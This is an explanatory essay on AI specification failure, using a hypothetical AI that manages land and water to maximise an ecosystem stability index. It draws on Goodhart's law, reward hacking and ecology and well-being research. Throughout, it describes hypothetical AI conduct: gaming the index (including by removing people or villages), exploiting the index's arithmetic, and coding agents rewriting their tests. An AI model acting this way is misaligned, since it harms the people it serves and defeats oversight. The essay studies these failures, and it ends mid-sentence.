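# When an AI maximises a proxy such as ecosystem stability instead of human flourishing

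## What it means to give an AI a proxy for a goal

People who build AI systems can rarely write down everything they want from them, so they choose a proxy, which is something they can measure and expect to rise and fall with what they care about. They then have the system increase the proxy. Much of the research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is about cases where the proxy keeps rising but what people care about does not.

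Suppose a very capable AI system controls land, water and energy across much of the world. It opens and closes dams, decides which fields get irrigation, routes electricity and sets land aside. Its designers want people to live good lives. They have seen that people tend to do well where nature is stable, where fish stocks hold up and rivers do not run dry, so they instruct the system to maximise an index of ecosystem stability. Nobody has built such an ecosystem steward.

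The closest published example to the steward comes from a BBC radio interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Wells draws on in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* Russell imagined a future climate-control system told to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels. The system works out that the easiest way is to get rid of human beings. If its designers forbid killing, it can reach the same end more slowly by persuading people to have fewer children. The steward is a gentler case to begin with, because its designers have a decent reason for their choice of index and a modest push for stability would probably do people good.

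### The terms, on this example

The *intended goal* is what the designers want, here human flourishing. The *proxy* is the simpler, measurable quantity they give the AI instead, here the ecosystem stability index. The index is also an *aggregate indicator*, one number that sums up the state of a large system, as GDP does for an economy. Ecologists measure stability in several ways (how little an ecosystem varies, how well it resists disturbance, how fast it recovers), and the index has to combine these measures into a single figure.

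Designers give an AI a proxy because the intended goal is hard to define in code. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and must define the word in terms that end in mathematical operators and memory addresses. He counted "ecological balance" among the values that raise the same difficulty. The steward's designers therefore replace flourishing with stability, and then replace what ecologists mean by stability with a formula over sensor readings.

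An *optimiser* is a system that searches for the actions that make a given quantity as large as possible. It needs a *reward function*, the rule that assigns a score to what the AI does or brings about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe it as the part that gives the agent the value of every combination of state and action. For the steward, the score for each month could simply be the value of the index at the month's end. A *policy* is the rule by which the AI chooses its action in each situation, such as "when the marsh is dry and the reservoir is more than half full, release water". Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, sets out how these parts fit together in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from scores. The designers supply a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number below one that makes later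 rewards count for less, and the system learns the policy that maximises the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the first month's score, R₁ the second's, and so on. People affect this sum only if they affect R.

The *true utility* of a state of the world is its value by the intended goal, and its *proxy utility* is its value by the proxy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a proxy that depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The remaining attributes are the *unmentioned features*. For the steward, these might include school places, drinking water, the right to stay in one's village, and many things nobody thought to list.

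An invented example shows how true and proxy utility diverge. A valley has 100 units of water. The stability index equals w, the number of units that reach the wetlands. People need healthy wetlands, but they also need h, the water that goes to homes and farms. Each extra unit for either use benefits them less than the one before, so let true utility be √w + √h. When the steward takes over, the wetlands get 20 units.

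| Water to wetlands (the index) | Water to homes and farms | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

From 20 to 50, the index and people's welfare rise together, so an inspector who checked the valley in those years would report that the index works. Past 50, the index keeps rising but welfare falls. At 80, people are back where they started, and at the index's maximum they have no water. *Optimisation pressure* is how far the search for a higher proxy score pushes the world, or the policy, from where it began. Here it is how far the valley moves down the table. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people make it a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in the training of language models, where a high proxy reward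 goes with real quality early on, but strong optimisation then drives the policy towards unusual outputs for which the reward no longer matches quality.

We can't draw conclusions about real valleys from the numbers in the table. If homes and farms had their own water supply, there would be no turning point, and the steward could fill the wetlands without leaving anyone worse off. Whether maximising an index harms people depends in large part on whether raising it takes resources they need.

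### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic form of this warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He noted that early checkers programs could outplay the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and took this as evidence that a machine's strategy can surprise its makers. He then imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably have wiped humanity out. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may secure "a nominal victory on points" and lose the country. Wiener also described a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy.

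Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Later writers often quote this line without its condition, which is that people cannot efficiently interfere with the machine once they have started it, because its action is too fast and cannot be undone.

In the best-known example of a badly chosen goal, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a well-meaning team that mistakenly gives a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It turns the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. In the same passage, he raised a subtler possibility that fits the steward better, a "false utopia" that people might now judge desirable but in which "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly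 lost". A planet with clear rivers and unbroken forest could be a false utopia of this kind.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom gave the name "perverse instantiation" to cases in which an AI satisfies the words of a request in a destructive way that nobody foresaw. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile, and which alters their facial muscles or brain chemistry without otherwise changing their lives. A commentary published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, attributes the failure to foresee such outcomes to programmers' biases and mental filters, which lead them to picture an AI that makes good jokes and overlook other ways of producing a smile.

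In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) explained that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he wrote, the result may be very bad. The water table shows how this happens. The index doesn't penalise water in homes. Household water goes to zero only because every unit, including the last, raises the index a little when it flows to the wetlands. *Edge instantiation*, an essay on the same effect, treats it as a systematic tendency rather than an accident of vague wording. For example, the plan with the most smiles makes each smile as small as possible to leave room for more.

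The word "often" in Russell's remark matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that his claim is not obviously true. It is likely to hold when the system drives the variables in its objective to values that would never occur naturally, but it may not hold when those variables only have to take plausible values. As the post's title indicates, though, minimising variance can also be dangerous. The steward's designers therefore can't assume their system is safe just because a stability index rewards steady values rather than extreme ones. An AI that must keep fish stocks within a narrow band has a reason to remove whatever makes them fluctuate, including fishing villages.

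### What a specification failure is not

A *specification failure* is harm caused by an AI pursuing its objective as written when that objective is not what its designers meant. Other failures of powerful systems call for different remedies.

Incompetence is the easiest failure to distinguish from a specification failure, because the index falls. If the steward misjudges a flood and a delta silts up, it has failed by its own measure, and a better model of rivers would help. In a specification failure, the index is high and the steward has done its work well, so a better model of rivers makes matters worse. In a 2022 essay, Russell attributes the danger to the combination of a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. He adds that this does not require a conscious machine that comes up with its own objectives.

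Misuse requires someone who wants or accepts the harm. A government that used the steward to dry out a rebellious province would be misusing it, and the fault would lie with the government's aims. In 2003 Bostrom distinguished creators who build a superintelligence to serve only themselves from a well-meaning team that gets the goal wrong. Misuse and a mistaken goal can also occur together. Russell describes a villain who removes the safeguards to take over the world, but deploys a badly designed system that destroys it instead.

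*Goal misgeneralisation* is harder to separate from specification failure, since both end with a capable AI that pursues the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the AI learns a goal other than the one written down. Suppose the steward trained in simulated landscapes where stable ecosystems always had dense tree cover, and it learned to pursue tree cover. Put in charge of a steppe, it plants forest, the grassland collapses and the index drops. The reward function scored every training run correctly, and rewriting it to include human needs would not by itself fix the fault, because the AI was never following the reward function. Some authors use the terms more loosely. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and near relatives of *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy score in a way that fails or harms the intended goal. The distinction helps an engineer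 decide what to check: the index if the wetlands thrive while the towns empty, or the training if the index falls as the forests spread.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting disaster from the steward, or from any very capable system with a similar objective, runs as follows.

1. The indicator omits things that matter to human flourishing.
2. Some states that the AI could bring about score higher on the indicator and are ruinous for what it omits.
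3. A capable optimiser finds those states and prefers them.
4. Nobody corrects it in time.

If all four premises are true, human flourishing collapses while the index rises. If any one is false, the argument fails. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give all four together about a 41% chance. The thought experiment defines the premises but is not evidence for them, and each one needs a different kind of evidence.

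Checking the first premise requires comparing what a stability index includes with what people need to live well, which is a task for ecology and wellbeing research. There is also a general reason to expect the index to leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to contracts, which lawyers and economists have long known to be incomplete. Designers fail to think of every circumstance, decide that covering one more isn't worth the effort, or want something that no one yet knows how to implement. However, an omission does no damage if the missing thing always improves along with the index.

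The second premise denies that possibility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off. Whether those conditions hold for actual land and water depends on how limited the resources are and how much of them the AI controls. An AI with authority over a single nature reserve may be unable to cause ruin.

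Experiments bear mostly on the third premise, which claims that the optimiser both finds the ruinous states and prefers them. Whether it finds them depends on its capability, which researchers can test by comparing weak and strong optimisers on the same proxy. "Prefers" means only that it ranks them higher, which follows if the AI really does maximise the index. A trained system might not, as goal misgeneralisation shows. Wang and colleagues collect many cases of reward hacking in current models, from padded and flattering answers to coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. These cases are good evidence that trained systems exploit gaps in a score. But they involve text and software, where odd strategies are easy to try, so they don't establish how far the tendency would carry over to running a river basin.

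The evidence for the fourth premise concerns people and institutions as much as machines, because it covers who watches the system, who has the authority to stop it, and how quickly they can act. Wiener saw that the power to switch a machine off is not enough. He compared its owners to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. The steward's owners do have a signal, but it is the index, which is rising. They would still notice dry taps within a day, but they might miss a slow fall in the number of villages that still have farmland.

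## What ecosystem stability measures and what it leaves out

Ecologists use "stability" for many different quantities, so the steward's designers would have to choose among them before writing a formula. Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, reviewed 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts and judged the general term too ambiguous to be useful. They proposed narrower properties in its place: staying essentially unchanged, returning to a reference state after a temporary disturbance, and persisting through time. They also warned against inferring the stability of a whole system from one property in one situation, as someone would by treating a single index as the condition of a planet's ecosystems.

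Ecologists have argued for half a century about whether diverse ecosystems are more stable. The dissertation *The stability-diversity-complexity debate of theoretical community ecology* attributes their conflicting results to unclear concepts of stability, diversity and complexity. A philosophical paper, *Methods and metaphors in community ecology*, questions several prominent definitions of stability because they turn a question about nature into an exercise in deduction.

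### The main measures

Suppose a marsh holds reeds, insects, fish and birds, and none of these populations is growing or shrinking. Ecologists call this state an equilibrium. If something moves each population slightly away from it, the displacements, written as a list x, change according to

dx/dt = Ax

where A is the *community matrix*. Its entry in row i and column j is the effect of species j on the growth of species i. Theorists still work with such matrices. Akjouj (2024), in *Complex systems in ecology*, reviews models in which the population xᵢ of species i changes at the rate xᵢ(rᵢ − xᵢ + Σⱼ Γᵢⱼxⱼ), where rᵢ is the species' own growth rate and Γᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on it. At an equilibrium where every species survives, the community matrix has xᵢΓᵢⱼ off the diagonal and −xᵢ on it, if Γ covers only effects between different species.

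The displacements grow or shrink as e^(λt), where the λ are the eigenvalues of A. The long-run behaviour depends on the *dominant eigenvalue*, the one with the largest real part. If that real part is negative, the marsh returns to equilibrium, and if it is positive, the marsh moves away. The size of the real part determines how fast this happens. At −0.5 per year, a disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its original size in two years, while at −0.05 per year the same reduction takes twenty years.

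That period is one definition of *recovery time*. Field ecologists rarely know the matrix, so they can instead count the years until a population returns to within some margin of its old level. *Resistance* is how little a system changes in response to a shock. If a drought cuts the marsh's reeds from 100 tonnes to 70, its resistance to that drought is 0.7, however fast the reeds grow back.

*Variability over time* is the standard deviation of a population divided by its mean. A fish stock of 80, 100 and 120 tonnes in successive years has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so its variability is 0.2. A stock of 9, 10 and 11 tonnes has a variability of 0.1, so it is half as variable despite being a tenth of the size. Dividing by the mean lets ecologists compare large populations with small ones, but the result doesn't depend on how many fish there are.

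*Persistence* is how long a system or a species lasts, or the chance that it survives to a given date. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, argued that ecologists had borrowed their interest in constancy from physics and engineering, and that persistence matters more in a world full of surprises. He reserved "stability" for the ability to return to equilibrium, quickly and with little fluctuation. He used *resilience* for the ability of a system to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among its populations. (Grimm and Wissel use "resilience" for the return to a reference state, which is what Holling called stability.)

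The two properties can conflict. Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, an insect that broke out six times in the forests of eastern Canada after the early 1700s. Between outbreaks, predators and parasites keep the budworm rare, and balsam fir crowds the spruce and birch. If several dry years in a row coincide with an abundance of mature fir, the budworm escapes its enemies and destroys those trees. It then runs short of food and collapses, and in the meantime the spruce and birch regain ground. Insect numbers swing so widely that the forest counts as highly unstable, but Holling held that these swings allow all the species to persist. A steward that minimised variability would suppress the budworm, and on Holling's account the fir would then drive out the spruce and birch.

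Holling supported this with an analysis of thirty years of Canadian records on major forest insects. Populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely and could absorb extremes, while those in mild climates were steadier and coped less well with a bad year. The analysis compares regions, and insects in harsh climates may have evolved to cope, so it doesn't prove that stabilising a particular forest would make it fragile.

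### Why a maximiser might thin out nature

Tropical forests and coral reefs are complex and common, which led some ecologists to suppose that complexity stabilises ecosystems. In 1972 the theorist Robert May reached the opposite result for communities with random interactions. As Jacquet (2016) restates his condition, such a community can be stable only if

σ√(SC) < d

Here S is the number of species, C is the connectance (the probability that any two species interact), σ is the standard deviation of interaction strengths, and d is how strongly each species limits its own growth.

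Allesina and Tang (2012) explain the geometry behind the condition. If the community matrix has −d on its diagonal and random entries elsewhere, the eigenvalues of a large community lie inside a circle in the complex plane, centred at −d with radius σ√(SC). The community is stable when the whole circle lies to the left of zero, which requires a radius smaller than d. The right-hand edge of the circle gives the dominant eigenvalue, roughly −d + σ√(SC).

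In the table, d is 1, σ is 0.3 and C is 0.1. Recovery time is the time a disturbance takes to shrink to about 37% of its initial size.

| Species | σ√(SC) | Dominant eigenvalue | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.47 | −0.53 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 19.5 |
| 200 | 1.34 | +0.34 | no recovery |

With these values, a community becomes unstable above about 111 species. A steward that maximised the speed of return would have reason to halve a community of 100, because the remaining 50 species would recover about six times as fast. It could also speed up recovery by keeping all the species and cutting the links between them, for instance by fencing habitats off from one another. When d is 1, the eigenvalues average −1, so the dominant one cannot be lower than −1. A collection of species in separate enclosures, such as a zoo, scores exactly −1, the most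 stable result possible on this measure. Maximising the index could therefore ruin nature as well as neglect people.

In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang extend May's condition and show that predator–prey links stabilise a community, while mutualism and competition destabilise it. Predator–prey networks can be arbitrarily large and still stable if each predator is tightly coupled to its prey. May's limit on the number of species therefore does not always hold, and an AI steward with a good model might leave the predators alone. It would still have a reason to break up mutualisms such as pollination. Allesina and Tang also found that a realistic food-web structure makes stability less likely, so an AI maximising stability would not build a web like those in nature.

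Complex ecosystems also do exist, and Barzel (2020) describes a seeming contradiction between theory and practice that has kept May's question open since 1972. Part of the problem is that the eigenvalue describes only small displacements. Holling noted that some models that look unstable near their equilibrium settle into regular cycles, and a community that cycles for centuries is not collapsing.

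May's condition also compares whole communities assembled at random. It does not give the effect of removing one species from an existing web, and such a removal can make the rest less stable. The table therefore does not predict that the steward would halve a rainforest. It still gives conservationists reason to worry, because it shows that having more species does not in itself raise a community's score on this measure. A maximiser will therefore accept a community with fewer species whenever that community returns to equilibrium faster.

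### Stable states that nobody wants

An ecosystem can have more than one equilibrium. Holling called the set of states from which a system returns to a given equilibrium that equilibrium's *domain of attraction*. If a disturbance pushes the system out of this domain, the system moves toward a different equilibrium. The usual textbook example is a shallow lake that can be clear, with plants on its bed, or turbid, with so much algae that plants can't get enough light.

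An invented model shows how a stability measure can favour the turbid lake. Let p be the share of the lake bed that plants cover, and suppose that it changes each year at the rate

dp/dt = p(p − 0.6)(1 − p)

Below 60% cover, the plants die back to nothing and the lake turns turbid. Above 60%, they spread over the whole bed and the lake stays clear. With only one variable, the dominant eigenvalue is the slope of the plants' rate of change against cover, taken at the equilibrium. It is −0.6 per year for the turbid lake and −0.4 for the clear one, so after a small disturbance the turbid lake recovers in 1.7 years and the clear lake in 2.5. The turbid lake also has the wider domain of attraction, so it takes a larger change in cover to shift it to the other state. A steward scored on either property would therefore kill the plants. If the threshold were 30% instead of 60%, the clear lake would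 score higher on both, and the steward would protect it. Neither score takes into account whether people can drink the water or catch fish in it.

Holling's lake examples show that degradation can last in real ecosystems. Where towns poured sewage into a lake, algae bloomed, oxygen fell and some plankton species suddenly vanished. When the towns later diverted the sewage, the lakes recovered only gradually because nutrients had built up in the sediment. Before 1930, fishing fleets on the Great Lakes took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish for years until the stocks collapsed, and they showed no sign of returning after fishing eased. These cases are weaker evidence for the claim than the model is, because a lake that slowly recovers has not settled permanently into a bad state, and sturgeon mature so late that even a healthy population would take a long time to rebuild. Holling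 also reported wide fluctuations in the enriched lakes, which would worsen their score on an index of variability.

### What an average hides

The steward's index has to combine thousands of local measurements, and the Living Planet Index gives some idea of what can go wrong. The conservation organisation WWF publishes it to track the abundance of wild vertebrates, not stability, but it is an aggregate indicator of nature that governments use. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* (McRae, Cornford and colleagues, 2025) dates the index's development for policy to the years after 2002, when the Convention on Biological Diversity set a target for slowing biodiversity loss. According to Our World in Data, the 2026 edition reports an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022 across 34,836 populations.

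The Living Planet Index is built on a geometric mean of proportional changes in population size, which can move in the opposite direction from the total number of animals. Many readers misread its 73% fall as a loss of 73% of the animals. If one population falls from 100 animals to 1 and another grows from 100 to 2,500, the proportional changes are 0.01 and 25. Their geometric mean is 0.5, so the index halves while the total rises from 200 to 2,501.

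Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, tested how much a few extreme populations affect the index. In a data set of 14,700 populations, the index had fallen by more than 50% since 1970. When they left out the 354 populations with the steepest declines, 2.4% of the total, it rose slightly. When they left out the fastest-growing 2.4% instead, the decline deepened to 71%. After using a statistical model to separate the extreme clusters from the rest, they found no overall trend in the remaining 98.6% of populations, though typical populations were clearly declining in three groups of animals in the Indo-Pacific.

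Murali, Caetano and colleagues (2022), in *Emphasizing declining populations in the Living Planet Report*, objected that removing only the worst cases leaves the best ones to pull the average up. On an updated data set they trimmed both ends equally, 3.1% of populations in all, and the decline barely changed, from 67% to 65%. In reply, Leung's team simulated 10,000 populations in which 5% crashed, 2.5% boomed and the rest had no average trend. The simulated index fell by 56%, and trimming 3% from the two ends left a decline of 54%. Because trimming can leave the decline almost unchanged even when most populations are stable, it can't show that decline is typical. Murali and colleagues also worried that the database over-represents protected areas, where animals probably fare better, and the reply does not resolve this.

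Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues (2022), in *Do not downplay biodiversity loss*, argued that Leung and colleagues' method, which uses year-to-year changes, would fail to detect global warming in the temperature record. Leung's team called the comparison a false equivalence, because their analysis pools thousands of populations and could detect an average decline as small as 0.2% a year if all populations changed alike. Loreau and colleagues nevertheless agreed that aggregate indices can hide meaningful variation, which is the point that matters for the steward, whoever is right about vertebrates.

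An AI could also exploit the arithmetic behind an index such as the Living Planet Index. The calculation uses logarithms, which have no value at zero, so the index's compilers replace zero counts with small numbers. *The Living Planet Index is not a reliable measure of population changes*, a post on a critique of the index, explains that this exaggerates decline when the zeros come at the end of a record. Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova have since defended the critique against a reply by McRae and others. This biases the index for people who read it, but an AI scored on such an index could gain a great deal by keeping a handful of animals alive in every dying population. It could also offset a 99% loss in a population of 100,000 by breeding a population of two frogs up to 200.

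### Where people come into the measures

None of these measures contains a term for how well anyone lives. People can still affect the score, in ways that depend on the measure.

| Measure | Best possible score | How people enter |
|---|---|---|
| Return to equilibrium | Fast return from any small displacement | As one species in the matrix, or not at all |
| Resistance | No change under a shock | As a source of shocks |
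| Recovery time | Immediate recovery | As a source of shocks, or as labour for repairs |
| Holling's resilience | Relationships survive any change | As a disturbance, unless the designers count them as part of the system |
| Variability | Populations never change | Through the fluctuations that harvests and land use cause |
| Persistence | Nothing disappears | As a cause of extinctions, or as one species that must survive |

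In his account of the lakes, Holling treats people as a disturbance, through their waste and fishing. That makes sense for an ecologist studying how a lake responds, but it is a poor basis for a score that an AI maximises, because the score leaves out the food people got from fishing.

Adding people to the system as a species helps less than it might seem. In the equations that Akjouj reviews, people would be another population xᵢ with a row and a column of effects, and the steward would value them for their effect on the dominant eigenvalue. Under a measure of persistence, a few thousand people in a well-guarded reserve would count as a surviving species just as eight billion would. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold made stability part of a moral standard for how people treat the land, but that standard presupposes people whose lives matter for other reasons.

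Leaving human flourishing out of the measure need not hurt anyone. If villagers clear ditches and keep grazing animals off young reeds, a marsh recovers faster with them there, and an AI steward maximising stability has a reason to keep them. But their place depends on their usefulness, and they would lose that place if the steward found a more efficient way to clear ditches.

### What human managers did with single targets

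People have long pursued narrow ecological targets. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, argued that top-down management tends to reduce an ecosystem's natural variation, which makes the ecosystem less resilient and prone to crises. Efforts to control forest fires and budworm both fit this pattern. Holling (1981) concluded that managers prevented fires and saved balsam fir for a time, but that this success left forests open to larger and costlier outbreaks than any before.

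Managers have also caused trouble by keeping animal numbers steady. *Management of Dynamic Ecosystems* (Sweeney, 1990) describes a case where fungi were killing trees, but the overriding causes were a stable elk population and the suppression of fire. Management had "temporarily stabilized a system that was not intrinsically stable", and the habitat, which needed fires or floods to renew itself, got worse. An extract from Gunderson and Holling's *Panarchy* on the bookselling site AbeBooks describes flood control that increased vulnerability and pest control that made outbreaks chronic. In each of the book's examples, managers had targeted a single variable, such as the water level or the fish stock.

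German scientific foresters aimed to produce timber. Cox (2016), in *The pathology of command and control*, quotes the political scientist James Scott on what happened after they planted a single species of conifer. The hollow trees where owls and woodpeckers nested were gone, so the foresters put up nest boxes. They raised ant colonies and implanted them in the forest, where schoolchildren tended the nests, and they reintroduced spiders that had disappeared. This work, which they called "forest hygiene", had mixed results, and they kept planting one species.

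Cox generalises from such cases that managers simplify a system around an output they can measure and control, and sacrifice what they don't measure. The system then begins to deteriorate because it depended on some of the neglected parts. He also gives the opposing argument that pursuing one target can protect the rest of the system when the target depends on it. Much of the US Endangered Species Act is based on this idea, since protecting a species requires preserving its habitat. Some simplification is also unavoidable, because an agency that tried to measure everything would run out of resources first.

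These histories support the first premise well, because in them competent people with decent aims chose targets that omitted things they turned out to need. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because critics chose the cases to illustrate a theory. The histories are also weaker evidence about a very capable AI than they appear. The fire managers eventually failed by their own measure, when the big fires came. An AI steward that could predict those fires would let small ones burn, because large fires would lower its index too. Greater capability protects only the things that the index depends on.

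A forester also wants more than the target, unlike a pure optimiser or the reinforcement learners that researchers have trained on models of planetary boundaries. German foresters could notice that the owls had gone from a wood, although the timber figures did not count owls, and some cared enough to build nest boxes. A steward guided solely by its index would put up a nest box only if that raised the score.

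The histories also bear on the fourth premise, because they show how managers stop noticing. Holling and Meffe describe agencies that succeed at first, then lose sight of their original purposes, cut research and monitoring, and focus on making control more efficient. Meanwhile, society comes to depend on the control and demands more of it. If the steward kept a river steady for thirty years, towns would spread across the flood plain, and their residents would have good reason to oppose switching the steward off, even after they began to miss what it had taken from them.

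## Human flourishing as the goal that was meant

The steward's designers could have tried to measure flourishing directly instead of settling for stability. They would have had to decide what makes one person's life go well and how to combine billions of lives into a single score.

### What makes a life go well

Philosophers use *well-being* to mean whatever is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to things like money that only help people get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into three families, which identify it with pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of goods.

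*Hedonism* holds that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. It is plausible because it seems odd to say that something benefits you if you never enjoy it. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a hard case for hedonism, the *experience machine*. You would float in a tank for the rest of your life, having wonderful experiences that you took to be real. Some people refuse because others depend on them, so *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) asks readers to imagine that they are the last person alive. Most people still recoil, mainly because they want to do things in the actual world, not just seem to do them. Hedonism implies that they would be better off in the tank.

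This reaction doesn't refute hedonism, since people may dislike leaving the life they know. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine that they were already in such a machine, close to half chose to stay. Whether or not hedonism is true, a steward that had to maximise people's pleasure along with the stability index could move everyone into tanks in warehouses and turn the farmland into marsh.

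*Desire theories* hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The desired thing has to happen, whether or not it brings a feeling of satisfaction. These theories can therefore explain what is wrong with life in the tank, because someone there who wants to write a novel hasn't written one. But the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who grow up in deprivation often stop wanting what they think they can't have. A woman who never expected to go to school may not want schooling, and a simple desire theory then implies that she is no worse off without it. A steward scored on satisfied desires could exploit this, because teaching a village to want less water is cheaper than supplying more. Many desire theorists reply that only informed desires count. The steward would then need to know what people would want if they knew more, which nobody can observe.

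*Objective list theories* hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Health, friendship, freedom and a sense of meaning are common entries. The hard case is someone who has everything on the list and cares about none of it, such as a healthy, respected woman who has loyal friends but feels nothing for them or for her work. A list theorist can add enjoyment to the list, but the woman would still score well on everything else.

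A list of goods also needs weights. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that any theory could explain how to compare such different goods, because the comparison depends so much on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that people do compare them, for instance when they consider a well-paid job far from their friends and family. People can do this when choosing for themselves, but an index has to fix the weights in advance and for everyone.

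For ordinary policies, the choice of theory makes little difference. Clean water gives people pleasure, is something they want, and protects their health, which is on nearly every list of goods. The theories give different answers in unusual cases such as the tank, and a maximiser is much more likely than a city council to create such cases.

### What a flourishing survey measures

Researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities lead the Global Flourishing Study, the largest current attempt to measure flourishing across countries, and the polling firm Gallup carries it out. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) define flourishing as the relative attainment of a state in which every aspect of a person's life is good, including the community and environment they live in. Ecosystems are therefore part of the definition, though the study's main index covers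 only the individual.

That index has six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships, and financial security. Each domain has two questions, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, one question is about how satisfied they are with life as a whole, and another is about how often they worry about safety, food or housing. The index is the plain average of the twelve answers. None of the twelve questions is about freedom, although the wider survey covers it.

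*The Global Flourishing Study* reports average flourishing scores from its first wave of data, which Gallup collected mostly in 2023 from 202,898 adults in 21 countries and Hong Kong. The averages range from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia, with the United States at 7.11 and the United Kingdom at 6.79. Across all the countries, married people average 7.34 and divorced people 6.85, while employees average 7.20 and unemployed people 6.51. People who attend religious services more than once a week average 7.67, compared with 6.86 for those who never go. Scores are flat from age 18 to 49 and then rise, whereas earlier research on life satisfaction found a dip in middle age. The researchers take this as a sign that young people are doing worse than they used to.

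The countries' ranking depends on whether money is part of flourishing or only a means to it. The researchers don't settle this and publish the averages both ways. Without the two financial questions, India ranks 12th and Sweden 18th; with them, India ranks 19th and Sweden 13th. An AI scored on one version would have different priorities from one scored on the other.

Critics have focused on how Gallup asks the questions, since some people answered by telephone and others online. In *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates* (2025), Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui reviewed 23 earlier papers that had ignored this difference and found that the results change with the survey mode. In *Wellbeing, Youth and Survey Mode* (2026), Blanchflower and Bryson report that the evidence that young people are unhappy is clearest in web surveys and far weaker in telephone surveys. People were not randomly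 assigned to phone or web, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. In *Exploring the Nuances of Well-Being*, VanderWeele accepts survey mode as a limitation but rejects the broader charge that the study has found nothing new. He points out that married people report lower flourishing than single people in India and Tanzania, the reverse of the pattern in many other countries.

The wording of survey questions is a further problem. The two most common questions in this field ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, or which rung of an imaginary ladder they stand on. According to *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025), governments use both, but researchers had not established with current global data that the answers are comparable.

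People also drop out of surveys. Padgett, Cowden and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort update*, report that 62.0% of the original participants took part in the second wave and 53.6% in the third. In Hong Kong, only 12.9% took part in the third. Those who missed the second wave tended to be younger, single, less educated and out of work. Their flourishing scores had been only 0.10 points lower, so their absence hardly distorts the average so far. It would matter more if an AI's reward depended on that average, because the reward would rise whenever an unhappy person stopped responding.

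The survey leaves out some people and goods. Gallup interviews adults, so children appear only in what adults remember of their own childhoods, and the first wave included no low-income country. Respondents mainly describe how life seems to them. Willen, Williamson and Walsh (2025) raise a different concern in *Who gets to define flourishing?*, which tries to separate social science from theology in the measurement of flourishing. The Human Flourishing Program, the Harvard group behind the study, has agreed with critics that research on flourishing has paid too little attention to power, justice and the experience of minorities.

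### How to add people together

Even if everyone's well-being were known exactly, the designers would still have to choose how to combine each person's score into a total. They would face this choice if, for example, the steward had to compare two plans for a valley.

| | Scores | Total | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9, 9, 3 | 21 | 7 | 3 |
| Plan B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

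The steward picks Plan B if it maximises the total and Plan A if it maximises the average. If it considers only the worst-off person, it also picks Plan B, but for a reason unrelated to the number of people. More facts about the valley would not settle which rule is right.

Once an optimiser can change who lives in the valley, each rule has consequences that few people accept. Under the total rule, a hundred people who each score 0.3 beat both plans, with a total of 30. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name *repugnant conclusion* for the general result that, for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living has a higher total. Under the average rule, the steward could improve Plan A by getting rid of the person who scores 3, which raises the average to 9. Under the worst-off rule, one person alone at 6 is better than a thousand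 people at 9 plus one at 5.

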